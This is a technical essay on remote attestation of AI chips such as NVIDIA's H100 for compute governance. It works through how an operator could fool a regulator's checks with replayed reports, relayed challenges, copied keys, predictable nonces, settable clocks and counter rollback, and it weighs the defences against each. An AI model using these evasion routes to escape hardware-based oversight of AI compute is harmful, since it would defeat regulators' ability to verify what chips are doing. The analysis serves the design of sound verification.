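# Freshness, Replay and Relay in the Attestation of AI Chips

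## How an AI chip signs a report, and what the signature leaves open

Remote attestation lets a device prove to a distant party what firmware and settings it is running. The device records hashes of its own software, signs the record with a private key that stays inside the hardware, and sends the signed record to that party. Cloud customers already use it to check a rented machine before sending it confidential data.

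People who work on AI governance want to use the same procedure for a different purpose. Training a frontier AI model takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that these chips are a natural point for verification because developers need many of them and the supply chain is concentrated. A regulator, or a state checking on its treaty partner, would ask each chip for an attestation report, which is a signed statement about its firmware, settings or activity. The party that requests and checks the report is the verifier. The operator owns or runs the chips, controls the host computers and network around them, and may want to deceive the verifier.

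A report with a perfectly genuine signature can still deceive. How it can do so depends on what exactly the chip signs.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string, called a hash, and nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same hash. Changing a single bit of a device's firmware completely changes its hash. When the device records this hash and puts it in a report, the hash is called a measurement.

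A public-key signature uses a private key and a matching public key. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that this private key signed exactly these bytes. The check does not show when the message was signed or where the private key was at the time.

The verifier also needs a reason to believe that a public key belongs to a real chip. A certificate is a statement, signed with an authority's own key, that a given public key belongs to a given device. The authority's key may need a certificate too, and so on up to a root key that the verifier already trusts. This sequence is called a certificate chain.

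### From a fused key to a signed report

The best-documented case is NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU. It was the company's first GPU with full support for confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. NVIDIA has published only an outline of the mechanism. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by instrumenting NVIDIA's open driver code, intercepting calls between the software and the chip, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. NVIDIA's verification service has covered the next generation, Blackwell, since January 2025, according to the company's *Releases*.

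During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different private key, called the device identity key, into fuses on each H100. NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) states that the company keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. According to a reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, only one security processor inside the GPU can read the private key.

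The chip signs reports with a second key pair, the attestation key, rather than with its identity key. At each full reset, it derives the attestation key from a fused secret mixed with measurements of certain firmware. The derivation is deterministic, so the same chip with the same firmware derives the same key, and a change to any of that firmware produces a different one. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

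The full chain has five certificates, which cover the attestation key, the device identity, NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the chip model and NVIDIA's root. The GPU supplies the first two, and the driver on the host computer supplies the other three. Because someone may have tampered with the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy. It also uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

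To request a report, the verifier picks a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The request follows the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF for messages between a computer and its component devices. In version 1.1.4 of DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, the nonce is 32 bytes. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* also has customers generate a 32-byte nonce before they collect evidence from a GPU. Nertney gives a minimum of 128 bits (16 bytes).

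The GPU answers with 64 measurement records, each containing the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It adds a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Under the DMTF standard the answer also includes a random number from the device itself, and the signature covers the whole request and the whole response apart from the signature field. The verifier's nonce is therefore inside what the chip signs, along with the measurements, and an operator who alters either one invalidates the signature. (SPDM also permits requests for unsigned measurements. Those have no nonce field at all, so the verifier has to ask for a signature.)

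The verifier checks the hashes against NVIDIA's reference values, which it looks up using the version data. These values are in signed files that list the permitted hashes for each driver release and each version of the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored with the GPU. If any hash doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver, the program through which the host's operating system controls the GPU. The reply explains that the GPU's measurements include its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. The label "driver" is therefore misleading, and whoever controls the host can change the kernel driver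 without changing the report. A cloud customer can close this gap by having the CPU attest the driver separately. A regulator would need the operator's host to do the same.

### The verification service and its token

A verifier can run all these checks itself with NVIDIA's open-source tools, or it can send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which checks it and returns a signed token. A token in NVIDIA's format contains one overall verdict and a separate set of claims for each device. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the open-source tools also collect reports from GPUs outside confidential-computing mode.

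NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the claims a token can contain, including whether the report's signature verified, whether the measurements matched, the GPU model, a unique device identifier, and whether debugging was on. One claim repeats the nonce, and another shows whether the nonce in the report matches the one originally given to the GPU.

A regulator could easily put too much weight on that second claim. In the flow that Nertney describes, the software that requests the report generates the nonce and sends it to both the GPU and the service. If that software runs on the operator's machine, the operator controls the nonce. It could submit last month's report with last month's nonce, the two would match, and the token would have today's date. The service stores each pair of nonce and device for 24 hours and rejects a second submission, but each server instance keeps a separate record, and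 a report that the operator saved without submitting isn't in any of them. The regulator therefore has to send its own nonce and check that the token contains it.

Several parties have signed something by the time a token arrives, and it helps to keep their signatures apart.

| Item | Whose signature covers it |
|---|---|
| The verifier's nonce and the rest of the request | The chip, with its attestation key |
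| Measurements and version data | The chip, with its attestation key |
| The attestation key's certificate | The chip, with its device identity key |
| The device identity certificate | NVIDIA's provisioning authority |
| Reference values | NVIDIA |
| The verdict in the token | NVIDIA's verification service |
| The host's kernel driver, the chip's location, the workload | Nobody, in this flow |

### Four questions about a valid report

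A valid signature, with its certificate chain, shows that the signer is genuine, provided that the private keys have stayed inside the hardware. It does not show that the report is current, that the signer is the chip in question, or that this chip is where it should be and doing the work in question. NVIDIA similarly claims only that the procedure proves a GPU is genuine and shows that it runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.

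The signature does not show that a report is recent, since it verifies just as well a year after the chip made it. A report that contains the verifier's nonce, an unpredictable number, cannot be older than that nonce. But a new signature can cover old measurements. The DMTF standard allows for devices that cannot take new measurements on request, and a verifier who wants new values from such a device must have it reset first.

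The report contains an identity, but that alone doesn't show whether the right chip signed. The device identity certificate is unique to one chip, so the verifier learns which key is behind the signature. To link that key to a particular chip, the verifier needs its own registry of which device identity keys belong to which chips, owners and sites, and some assurance that nobody has copied the key. NVIDIA's checks don't compare the key with such a registry, so any genuine GPU with unrevoked certificates and the right measurements will pass. For NVIDIA's purpose, the comparison is hardly needed.

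The report contains no information about where the chip is or what work it is doing. Version 3.0 of the token defines 31 claims per device, and none is for a location, a host, an owner or a running program. The closest is an optional list that concerns the GPU's links to NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs to one another. NVIDIA collects IP addresses when it provides the service, but an address belongs to the machine that submitted the evidence, which may not be the one containing the GPU. The measurements concern firmware and configuration, and a chip can run a permitted job or a forbidden one on the same firmware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the H100 has no built-in sealed log, so the chip has no tamper-proof record of past activity to sign.

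### When the holder of the machine is the suspect

NVIDIA designed this system for a customer who rents a machine from a cloud company. The customer's programs run in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host's software. The virtual machine checks the GPU's report before sending the GPU any data.

The design assumes that the host may be hostile. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the adversary may control the host's operating system, watch and alter traffic between the CPU and the GPU, install other firmware on the GPU, or unplug and reattach it. Nertney adds basic physical attacks, such as a device on the connector that records traffic. Both exclude denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks on the chip, so the customer trusts whoever holds the machine not to open up the chip. That seems a fair assumption for a cloud company,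 which has a reputation to lose and little to gain from taking a GPU apart to read one tenant's data.

It is a poor assumption about an operator under investigation, who has the chips on its own premises for years and can hire experts. Gu and colleagues observe that invasive attacks run a high risk of permanently damaging the silicon. That risk deters someone who wants the data on one particular GPU, but an operator with hundreds of GPUs may be willing to ruin several.

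Denial of service also has different implications for a customer and a regulator. If a GPU fails to produce a report, the customer has suffered an outage and can take the data elsewhere. The regulator needs a rule for how many failures to tolerate, because a missing report may itself be the evasion.

The confidential virtual machine is also less useful to the regulator. In the commercial setting it belongs to the customer, who wants a true answer. Here the operator may well be the customer, or be working with the customer, in which case the software that requests the GPU's report belongs to the suspect. The regulator's nonce passes through the operator's network, host and driver before it reaches any chip. The signed report returns by the same route, which the signature does not cover.

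*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this arrangement, with the developer attesting and the regulator verifying, and judges that it needs further research and development before it is fit for governance on AI accelerators. Within one country, a cloud provider might serve as a trusted intermediary. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that between countries there may be no one whom all sides would trust with such a close view of their AI programmes. A token from NVIDIA's service raises a version of this problem, because a foreign government would have to trust an American company.

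### A site with 1,000 chips

A site might have 1,000 registered chips, of which 800 are compliant, meaning that they run the firmware and settings the rules require. The other 200 run a forbidden configuration, so a current report from any of them would contain the wrong measurements. The regulator asks for 1,000 reports. Because any edit to a bad report would invalidate its signature, the operator looks elsewhere for good ones.

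In a replay attack, the operator presents an old, genuine report as if it were current. For example, the operator might collect good reports from all 1,000 chips in January, reconfigure 200 of the chips in February, and hand over the January reports in March.

In a relay attack, the operator passes a live challenge to a different genuine device and returns that device's answer. A request meant for one of the 200 goes to one of the 800, or to what *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls "a compliant proxy elsewhere".

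Key copying means extracting a chip's private key from the hardware so that something other than the chip can sign with it. A program with the 200 chips' keys could sign whatever measurements the regulator hopes to see, with the right nonce and under the right identities.

How well each of these methods works for the operator depends on what the regulator checks besides the signature. Suppose the regulator sends a new nonce with every request, which rules out reusing the January reports, but accepts any genuine chip with good measurements. Then the 800 compliant chips can produce all 1,000 reports, with 200 of them signing twice. If the regulator also compares identities with its registry, it will find 800 distinct chips and 200 repeats. The operator now needs 200 more registered identities that can sign good measurements. It could copy the keys of the forbidden chips, or it could have arranged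 for the registry to list 200 compliant chips at this site that are actually elsewhere. In either case, the regulator would receive 1,000 current reports with valid signatures from 1,000 different registered identities, while the 200 forbidden chips kept running.

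## Getting a current report: nonces, timestamps, counters and epochs

The January reports can pass as current in March only if the regulator cannot tell when the chips made them. To date a report, the regulator needs the signature to cover something that ties the report to a moment. This could be a random number the regulator has just sent, a reading from the chip's clock, a running count, or a value broadcast to every chip at once.

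In 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published a general framework for remote attestation, the *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. It defines a report as fresh if its contents still reflect the device's latest state. In practice the verifier estimates when the device made the report and rejects anything older than a limit it chooses. The limit can't be zero, since a device may change state the instant after it signs. Every mechanism therefore amounts to a maximum age, and the important questions are how long that age is and whether the operator can extend it.

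### Nonces

The verifier generates a random number, called a nonce, stores it with the chip's identity and the time, and sends it to the chip. When the signed report comes back, the verifier checks that it sent the report's nonce to this chip, that the nonce is unused, and that the deadline has not passed. It then deletes the entry.

A report cannot be older than the nonce in it, so a verifier that sets a 30-second deadline for the reply accepts no signature more than 30 seconds old, even if the chip has no clock.

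A long deadline removes much of the assurance that a report is current. If the operator has 24 hours to reply, they can have a compliant chip sign in the first minute, switch it to the forbidden configuration, and deliver the report 23 hours later. If the chip was already running the forbidden configuration, the operator has a day to switch it back and have it sign. A deadline shorter than the time it takes to restart a chip prevents both.

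The IETF's standard for attestation tokens requires a nonce with at least 64 bits of entropy, so someone guessing it faces at least 2^64 equally likely values. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for devices that apply for certificates, sets the same minimum. It also forbids the issuer to use a nonce twice and includes an optional field for the nonce's expiry.

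A long nonce can still have little entropy. Suppose the regulator makes each day's nonce by hashing the date together with the chip's serial number. The nonce is 32 bytes long, looks random and never repeats, but the operator can compute it too. On 31 January, while the 200 chips are still compliant, the operator works out the next 365 nonces for each of them and has the chips sign all 73,000. On 1 February it reconfigures the chips. For the next year it answers each daily challenge with a stored report that has the right nonce, the right identity, good measurements and a genuine signature. The chip can't prevent this, because it signs whatever nonce the host passes to it and can't check who chose it.

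Less obvious mistakes have the same effect. If the regulator's random number generator takes its starting value from a clock that counts seconds, it has only 86,400 possible starting values a day, and an operator who knows the program can have a chip sign an answer for each. Even good random nonces are just as useful to the operator if the regulator draws them months ahead and the list leaks. The regulator should therefore draw each nonce from a cryptographic generator at the moment of the challenge.

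### How often random nonces repeat

Even truly random nonces can repeat, and an operator that kept the earlier report could then reuse it. If the regulator draws n nonces from N possible values, the expected number of matching pairs is about n²/(2N). When this number is far below one, it is also roughly the probability that any nonce repeats. For example, challenging 100,000 chips once a second for ten years would make n about 3.2 × 10¹³.

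| | Nonces drawn | Expected repeats, 64-bit | Expected repeats, 256-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 3.2 × 10^13 | 27 million | 4 × 10^-51 |
| One chip | 3.2 × 10^8 | 0.0027 | 4 × 10^-61 |

The 27 million repeats matter only if the regulator accepts a report from any genuine chip. If the regulator checks identities, the operator can't answer a challenge to one chip with an old report from another, so the row for one chip applies. About 270 of the 100,000 chips would then receive the same nonce twice in ten years. Each repeat would let the operator skip one challenge, with the next due a second later. Hiding a chip for an hour would take 3,600 repeats in a row.

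An operator would do better to build up a stock of answers to nonces of its own choosing. If a chip could sign 1,000 reports a second, the operator would hold 3.2 × 10^10 of them after a year. The chance that a given 64-bit challenge is in the stock would be about 1.7 in a billion. Even if the regulator sent a challenge every second for a year, the operator would have only about a 5% chance of a single match. With a 256-bit nonce the chance is negligible, and the H100 takes a nonce of that length (32 bytes) anyway, so the regulator has no reason to use a shorter one.

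### What the verifier has to store, and what a nonce leaves undated

At this rate, with a 60-second deadline, the regulator has 6 million challenges open at any time. Storing the nonce, identity and time for each challenge takes 48 bytes, or about 290 megabytes in total. Tschofenig and colleagues worry that attackers could exhaust this memory by requesting nonces and never using them, so they recommend short lifetimes, rate limits and a cap on open challenges. In their setting, the device asks for the nonce. If the regulator starts each exchange instead, it mostly avoids this problem because it decides how many challenges are open.

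A new signature can still cover old measurements. The IETF framework gives a way to date them, for example on a device that measures itself at start-up and stores the result until it has a connection and a nonce. The age of the measurement is then

(time report received − time nonce sent) + (time report signed − time value measured) < limit

The verifier measures the first difference with its own clock, but it must trust the device to report the second honestly. If a chip answers in 5 seconds with values measured at a start-up 40 days earlier, those measurements are 40 days and 5 seconds old. This is harmless if nobody can change the measured firmware without a restart, which would trigger a new measurement. But if software can change a setting while the chip is running, the old value may well be wrong.

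### Timestamps

With a timestamp, the chip reads its own clock and signs the time along with its measurements. It needs no challenge, so it can report on a schedule or store reports while offline. The verifier subtracts the signed time from its own clock time and checks that the difference falls within an acceptance window. It doesn't need to store anything about the chip unless it has to reject repeated copies of a report.

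The window has to allow for clock error. If a chip's clock can be wrong by up to d in either direction and delivery can take up to L, an honest chip with a slow clock can send reports that look d + L old on arrival, so the window must be at least that long. A clock that is fast by d makes reports look d younger than they are, so even the shortest workable window can accept a report that is 2d + L old. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day, or about ten and a half minutes a year. After a year without correction, and with a minute allowed for delivery, the oldest acceptable report is about 22 minutes old.

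Drift is therefore a minor problem compared with a clock that the operator can set. In January the operator moves the clock forward to 1 March, has the compliant chip sign a report, moves the clock forward another day, and repeats. This works for the same reason as the attack on predictable nonces, because future timestamps are known in advance. The IETF notes that many protected execution environments have no clock of their own and can reach only an outside one, which they can't trust. The claims that NVIDIA defines for its verification token do not include a time from the GPU's own clock.

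A clock that nobody can set is useful even if it isn't synchronised with anything. The IETF suggests one exchange with a nonce to find the clock's offset, followed by any number of timestamped reports. For example, the regulator sends a nonce at 12:00:00 and two seconds later receives a signed report in which the chip's clock reads 5,000,000 seconds since power-on. A later report that reads 5,003,600 must date from between 13:00:00 and 13:00:02.

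Under this scheme, the operator can replay old reports if the clock restarts from zero whenever the chip loses power. Suppose a compliant chip runs for 100 days, signing a report every hour, and the operator keeps the reports. The operator then restarts the chip and lets the regulator do its exchange early in the new run. The old reports contain clock readings that the new run has not reached, so the operator can submit each report when its reading falls due. To prevent this, the chip has to include in each report a value that changes at every restart, such as a random number drawn at power-on, and the regulator has to do a new exchange whenever that value changes.

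### Counters

A chip can also number its reports. Each time it signs a report, it adds one to a stored counter and includes the new number in the report. The verifier records the highest number it has accepted from each chip and rejects a copy of an earlier report because its number is too low.

A counter shows that report 58 came after report 57, but not when either was signed. In January the operator can have a compliant chip sign reports 58 to 422 in one afternoon and then release one a day for a year. The numbers rise without a gap and no report appears twice. A counter doesn't limit how old a report can be, so it can't replace a nonce or a clock.

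What it can add is evidence of missing reports, if the regulator insists on every number. That only works if the operator can't turn the counter back. Say the chip keeps its counter in a separate memory chip on the circuit board. The operator copies the memory, lets the GPU sign report 58 in a forbidden configuration, restores the copy and has the GPU sign a second report 58 in a permitted one. The regulator sees only the second. The counter therefore needs storage inside the protected part of the chip that can count up but never down. (Records of a chip's activity need the same protection, and counters can also help to expose a copied key; later sections take up both.)

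### Epoch markers

Sending a separate challenge to every chip in a large fleet creates a lot of traffic. The alternative is to broadcast one value, which the IETF framework calls an epoch identifier, to all of them. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, defines several concrete formats for this value and calls the system that broadcasts it the Epoch Bell.

At regular intervals the Bell sends a new marker to the chips and to the verifier. A chip puts the latest marker into its next report and signs it, and the verifier accepts the report if the marker is among the last few it has received. The verifier stores only those few markers, however many chips there are.

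The length of the epoch determines how old a report can be. Let E be the interval between markers and k the number of recent markers that the verifier accepts. A chip can sign a report as soon as a marker comes out, and the verifier drops that marker when k newer ones have arrived, so the maximum age is about kE. To choose k, let D be the longest time for a marker to reach a chip plus the time for the report to return. An honest chip keeps using a marker until the next one reaches it, so its last report with the old marker can arrive E + D after that marker went out. To accept that report, the verifier needs kE to be at least E + D, so the smallest k that works is 1 + D/E, with D/E rounded up.

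| Epoch length E | Delay D | Markers accepted k | Maximum age kE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 30 seconds | 2 | 48 hours |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 2 | 20 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 4 | 40 seconds |
| 1 second | 30 seconds | 31 | 31 seconds |

Shorter epochs reduce a report's maximum age towards the delay but never below it. According to Birkholz and colleagues, if the accepted period is too long, a device can sign a report while in a good state and release it later, and if it is too short, the verifier rejects distant devices as out of date.

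The marker must also be unpredictable, which some of the draft's formats are not. One is a counter that the Bell increases with each epoch. If a chip signs only the number, the operator can have it sign the next thousand numbers today. Irregular increments, which the draft suggests for privacy, don't prevent this, because the operator could have the chip sign every number in the range. The chip should therefore sign the whole marker, including the Bell's signature, which the operator can't produce in advance. If the nonce field is too small for the signed marker, the chip can sign a hash of it instead. Birkholz and colleagues also tell users to specify which formats they accept, since otherwise an attacker can pick the weakest.

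For devices on very slow links, the draft allows a list of markers to be delivered in advance, which the device then uses in order. This seems unsafe against a hostile operator, who, if able to read the list, could have the chips sign reports for every marker on the day it arrives. To prevent this, each chip would have to keep the list sealed and release one marker at a time, on a schedule set by a protected clock. But a chip with such a clock could sign the time instead.

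A marker shows only the earliest time a chip could have signed a report, which is a weakness when reports arrive late. If a report contains the marker from 3 May, the chip signed it after that marker came out, but possibly days later. Suppose a site receives broadcasts but can't send anything until 20 May. The operator could run a forbidden configuration for seventeen days, restore the permitted one, and then have the chips sign a report for every marker they missed. To rule this out, the regulator also needs evidence of the latest time the chip could have signed each report. Existing time-stamping services can supply it, because they sign the time together with a hash of whatever the customer submits. If the site can send out a 32-byte hash of each report on the day it is signed, the report itself can follow weeks later. If the site can't send even the hash, the chip needs its own clock.

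An attacker can also interfere with the broadcast. The IETF warns that someone who can alter markers could hold every participant in one epoch forever, and that someone who delays them could make a verifier accept old evidence as new. Signatures prevent alteration, and sequence numbers reveal missing or reordered markers, but neither reveals a uniform delay. An operator that delays markers to its own chips only makes their reports fail. But if the regulator's checking equipment is at the site and receives its markers over the operator's network, the operator can keep that equipment in an old epoch, so that it accepts old reports as new. Such equipment needs a direct connection to the Bell or its own clock.

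The draft also defines the "epoclet", a format for a verifier that runs on many servers, where a nonce issued by one server may come back to another. An epoclet contains the time in whole seconds and an authentication code that the servers compute with a shared secret key. Any server can confirm that the pool issued it and check its age without storing anything. The operator can't compute future epoclets without the key. But because no server records which epoclets have come back, the same report can pass repeatedly until the window closes. An epoclet is also 44 to 64 bytes long, which is too long for the H100's nonce field, so the chip would have to sign a hash of it and the operator would have to return the original with the report.

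Birkholz and colleagues recommend that each report in a large fleet bind the marker to the device's identity and, where feasible, to a nonce from the verifier, which makes the reply unique. A regulator might use markers for routine reports from all 1,000 chips and send individual nonces to a random sample.

### A verification service in the middle

So far the regulator has received the chip's report itself. If it receives only a verification service's token, the exchange has two stages, and a nonce that ensures freshness in one stage does not ensure it in the other.

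In one arrangement in the IETF framework, the service sends a nonce to the device, checks the report and returns a token, which the device keeps like a passport. Later the regulator (the "relying party" in the IETF's terms) sends a second nonce, and the device returns the token with that nonce. The second nonce shows that the reply is new, but the token might date from last week. To work out the token's age, the regulator needs to know how much time passed between the device making the report and sending the reply. That figure comes from the device's side, and the regulator can't trust it if the operator's host supplies it.

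Intel's Trust Authority is a service of this type. It checks the CPU's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. In Intel's *Getting Started* (2024), which covers an older kind of CPU enclave, the client first requests a nonce, which consists of a random value, an issue time and Intel's signature over both. The client puts the value and the time into the evidence, followed by its own data, and sends everything back, so Intel can tell that the evidence is new. The regulator takes part only if it arranges for its own nonce to be in the client's data and checks for it in the token.

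Intel's option for checking only a GPU is weaker. According to Intel (2026), its client software both collects the evidence and generates the 32-byte nonce. If that software runs on the operator's machine, the operator can replay an old report, as in NVIDIA's own flow. A report saved in January could then appear in an Intel token with today's date. Intel also classes the nonce claim as informational and advises against using it in the automatic policies that decide whether a token passes, so a regulator would have to read the nonce from the token and check it separately.

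In Intel's sample token for a CPU and several GPUs, the GPUs share one nonce and the CPU's data contains a different one. Sharing a nonce doesn't weaken freshness, but the regulator still has to check that each report has a different identity and know which of the two nonces it chose.

Tokens can be replayed too. The sample token expires 300 seconds after issue, and Intel's rules forbid anyone to accept it from then on. A regulator that checks the signature but ignores the expiry will accept a January token in March. Even a regulator that checks both will accept a token that the operator has stored for nearly five minutes. If the service's nonce is valid for N seconds, the evidence behind the token can be up to about N + 300 seconds old, because the operator can collect evidence as soon as the nonce arrives, submit it just before the nonce expires, and present the token just before the token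 expires. Each Intel token also has a unique identifier, so a regulator that records the identifiers can refuse to accept the same token twice.

Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* describes a service that lets a program request a token with up to six nonces of 10 to 74 bytes each. The service copies the nonces into the token, so a regulator's nonce there proves that Google signed the token after the regulator sent the nonce. It doesn't prove that the chip signed anything after that, which would require the chip's own signature to cover the nonce.

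*Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (Moustafa, Niemi and colleagues, 2023) presents a protocol that uses a single nonce from the first challenge to the final verdict. The relying party is a small sensor that checks a phone before sending it data, and it can reach the verification service only through that phone. A regulator whose messages all pass through the operator's network is in a similar position. The sensor draws a 128-bit nonce and encrypts it, together with the intended phone's identity, under a key it shares with the service. The phone includes this encrypted challenge in its signed evidence. The service decrypts the challenge, checks the evidence and returns a verdict encrypted together with the same nonce and identity. The phone can't reuse an old verdict, because it would contain the wrong nonce. Moustafa and colleagues checked the design with ProVerif, a program that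 searches protocols for attacks, assuming that nobody has compromised the service or the phone's protected hardware.

An operator whose chip's certificate has been revoked could also replay an old response to a revocation check that showed the certificate as valid. NVIDIA's verifier therefore sends a separate nonce with each revocation query, and the token includes a claim that shows whether the response contained that nonce.

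A service can also make an honest operator late. Intel warns that the nonce may expire before the request is complete if NVIDIA's service is slow, and that no token comes back if the service is down. It recommends that client software try again. This is good advice for a cloud customer, but a regulator has to be more careful, because the operator can slow its own connection to the service and then claim there was an outage. Each retry should use a new nonce and a new report, because extending the old nonce would give the operator extra time whenever it wanted. The regulator should also count the failures.

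A better solution is to take the slow call to NVIDIA's attestation service out of the timed part. The operator sends the chip's signed report straight to the regulator, who notes when it arrived. The report is fresh if it contains the regulator's nonce and arrived before the deadline, even if NVIDIA's service then takes an hour to confirm the measurements. Intel offers a local verifier that avoids the live call, although the verifier still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status.

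### Which mechanism suits which chip

An online chip can answer a challenge within seconds. An intermittently connected chip goes hours or weeks without a connection. An offline chip has no network link, so an inspector has to collect its reports in person.

| Mechanism | Oldest report that can pass | Online | Intermittently connected | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce for each chip | The reply deadline | Best choice | Good at each connection; leaves the gaps undated | Works when an inspector brings the nonce |
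| Timestamp from a protected clock | Acceptance window plus clock error | Rarely needed | Best choice for the gaps, with a nonce exchange at each connection | Only way to date reports made between visits |
| Counter in the chip | No limit | Useful alongside a nonce | Reveals missing reports | Gives the order of reports, without dates |
| Broadcast epoch marker | Number of accepted markers times epoch length | Good for large fleets | Good for prompt reports; late ones need an outside timestamp | Unsuitable |
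| Marker list delivered in advance | Back to the day the list arrived | No advantage | Unsafe if the operator can read the list | Unsafe if the operator can read the list |

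## Covering the time between checks

A regulator that sends unpredictable nonces and enforces a 30-second deadline knows that each chip signed its report within the last 30 seconds, but not what the chip was doing an hour earlier. At the site with 1,000 chips, the operator could run the forbidden configuration on 200 of them from Monday night to Friday morning, restart them with the permitted firmware, and answer a challenge at noon on Friday with current, accurate reports from all 200.

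Security engineers call this problem the gap between time of check and time of use. The verifier checks a device at one moment and relies on the result at other times, when the device may be in a different state. The literature review *Remote Attestation* (2021) uses the name more loosely, applying it to replay attacks. A nonce stops those, but it can't help with Friday's reports, because the chips did sign them on Friday.

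### What the H100 measures at start-up

The length of the gap depends on when the chip takes its measurements. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) divides the H100's measurements into groups, some of which are static and some of which can change after start-up.

| Group | Examples | What sets the values, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware configuration | Fuses that control debugging and revoke old firmware | NVIDIA, at manufacture |
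| Start-up firmware | Firmware stored with the GPU, and its data tables | The GPU, as it starts |
| Driver-supplied firmware | Code for the GPU's security processors | The host's driver, as it loads |
| Hardware initialisation | Firewalls, state of the debugging interfaces | Firmware and driver, during start-up |
| Run-time states | Secure or insecure mode of each engine | Trusted GPU software, at run time |
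| Dynamic states | Software state of the GPU's engines | Drivers or other software, after start-up |

Software on the host can request a report at any time, but the request doesn't make the GPU measure everything again. The GPU keeps its measurements in protected storage, and its reporting firmware fetches and signs the stored values. In the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, the chip needs some of its firmware measurements during start-up to derive the attestation key, which also suggests that it takes those measurements before any request.

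An old firmware measurement from an H100 is still reliable if the GPU hasn't been reset since, because the firmware can't be changed without a reset. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the hardware prevents any change to the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. Switching confidential-computing mode on or off also requires a reset. The attestation report therefore covers the period back to the last reset, but the regulator doesn't know when that reset happened. NVIDIA's list of claims includes neither uptime nor a reset count. The attestation key doesn't show whether a reset has occurred either, because the same firmware produces the same key after each reset.

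A cloud customer has little need for this information. In NVIDIA's flow, the customer checks the GPU once, before running any program, and then exchanges encrypted data with it. A reset destroys the session keys, and Nertney explains that the GPU won't set up a new session without another reset. If the host resets the GPU during a job, the session fails and the customer notices. The regulator has no session with the GPU (a later section considers what one would add), so it needs the reset to appear in the report.

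Some changes don't require a reset. Drivers and other software can alter the dynamic states and then restore them, and the attestation report doesn't include the host's kernel driver. A forbidden training job can also run on permitted firmware.

An attacker may also exploit a bug in the firmware while it runs. Asokan and Paverd point out in *Remote Attestation* that conventional attestation hashes programs as they load, so it can't capture attacks such as return-oriented programming, which makes a program run fragments of its own code in an order its designers never intended. This leaves the code and its hash unchanged. C-FLAT, which Asokan and Paverd helped to design, instead measures the path a program takes by updating a running hash at each block of code the program enters. A loop would produce a different hash for every number of repetitions, so C-FLAT records loops separately, with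 a count for each path through them. The prototype traced a single-purpose program on a Raspberry Pi 2. A successor, LO-FAT, avoids the slowdown of software tracing by tracing in hardware. But GPU firmware has far more paths than a small embedded program, and measuring them seems a long way from practical use on an AI chip.

### Reset counts and event logs

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers, already signs the kind of information that the H100's token lacks. Arch Linux's *tpm2_gettime*, the manual page for a command that requests it, lists five values:

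- the time since the TPM last started, in milliseconds
- the total time it has had power
- the number of resets
- the number of lesser restarts since the last reset
- a flag that shows whether the TPM may have reported a higher clock reading before

TPM version 2.0 includes the same clock and counts whenever it signs its measurements.

Suppose a GPU's attestation report also included its uptime and a count of its resets. Monday's report gives 40 days and 14 resets. If Friday's report gives 44 days and 14 resets, Monday's firmware ran the whole time. If Friday's report instead gives three hours and 16 resets, the chip restarted twice, the last time three hours earlier, and could have run anything between the two reports.

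To close the gap, *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) requires that the verifier be able to establish the integrity of a device's memory, however long the interval between checks and however briefly malware was present. It defines this as a property of the device, not of the schedule of checks. A trustworthy reset count would bring the H100's firmware close to this standard, since nobody can replace the firmware without a reset.

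The host's own TPM can't supply the reset count, because the operator can reset a GPU while the server around it keeps running, and the TPM's number wouldn't change. The GPU's own counter should also be one that the operator can't clear, unlike the TPM's, which counts resets since somebody last cleared the TPM. Otherwise, the operator could clear the counter and then reset the chip 14 times to get back to Monday's number.

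But a reset is only weak evidence of a violation. In confidential mode, the GPU allows one driver load per start, and after a customer's virtual machine exits, it stays locked until the next reset. A cloud company may therefore reset a GPU several times a day in normal operation, so the regulator needs a log of which firmware the chip started after each reset.

TPMs use a simple rule that makes a log hard to falsify. The chip stores one hash, and for each new event it replaces the stored value with

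H_new = H(H_old | event)

where the bar means that the chip joins the two strings before hashing them. Say a GPU starts permitted firmware A, then forbidden firmware F, then A again. Beginning from zero, the stored value becomes H(0 | A), then H(H(0 | A) | F), and then the hash of that value joined to A. The chip signs only the final hash, and the operator hands over the list of events. The regulator repeats the calculation and compares. If the operator leaves out F, the result doesn't match, and nobody can in practice find another list that does.

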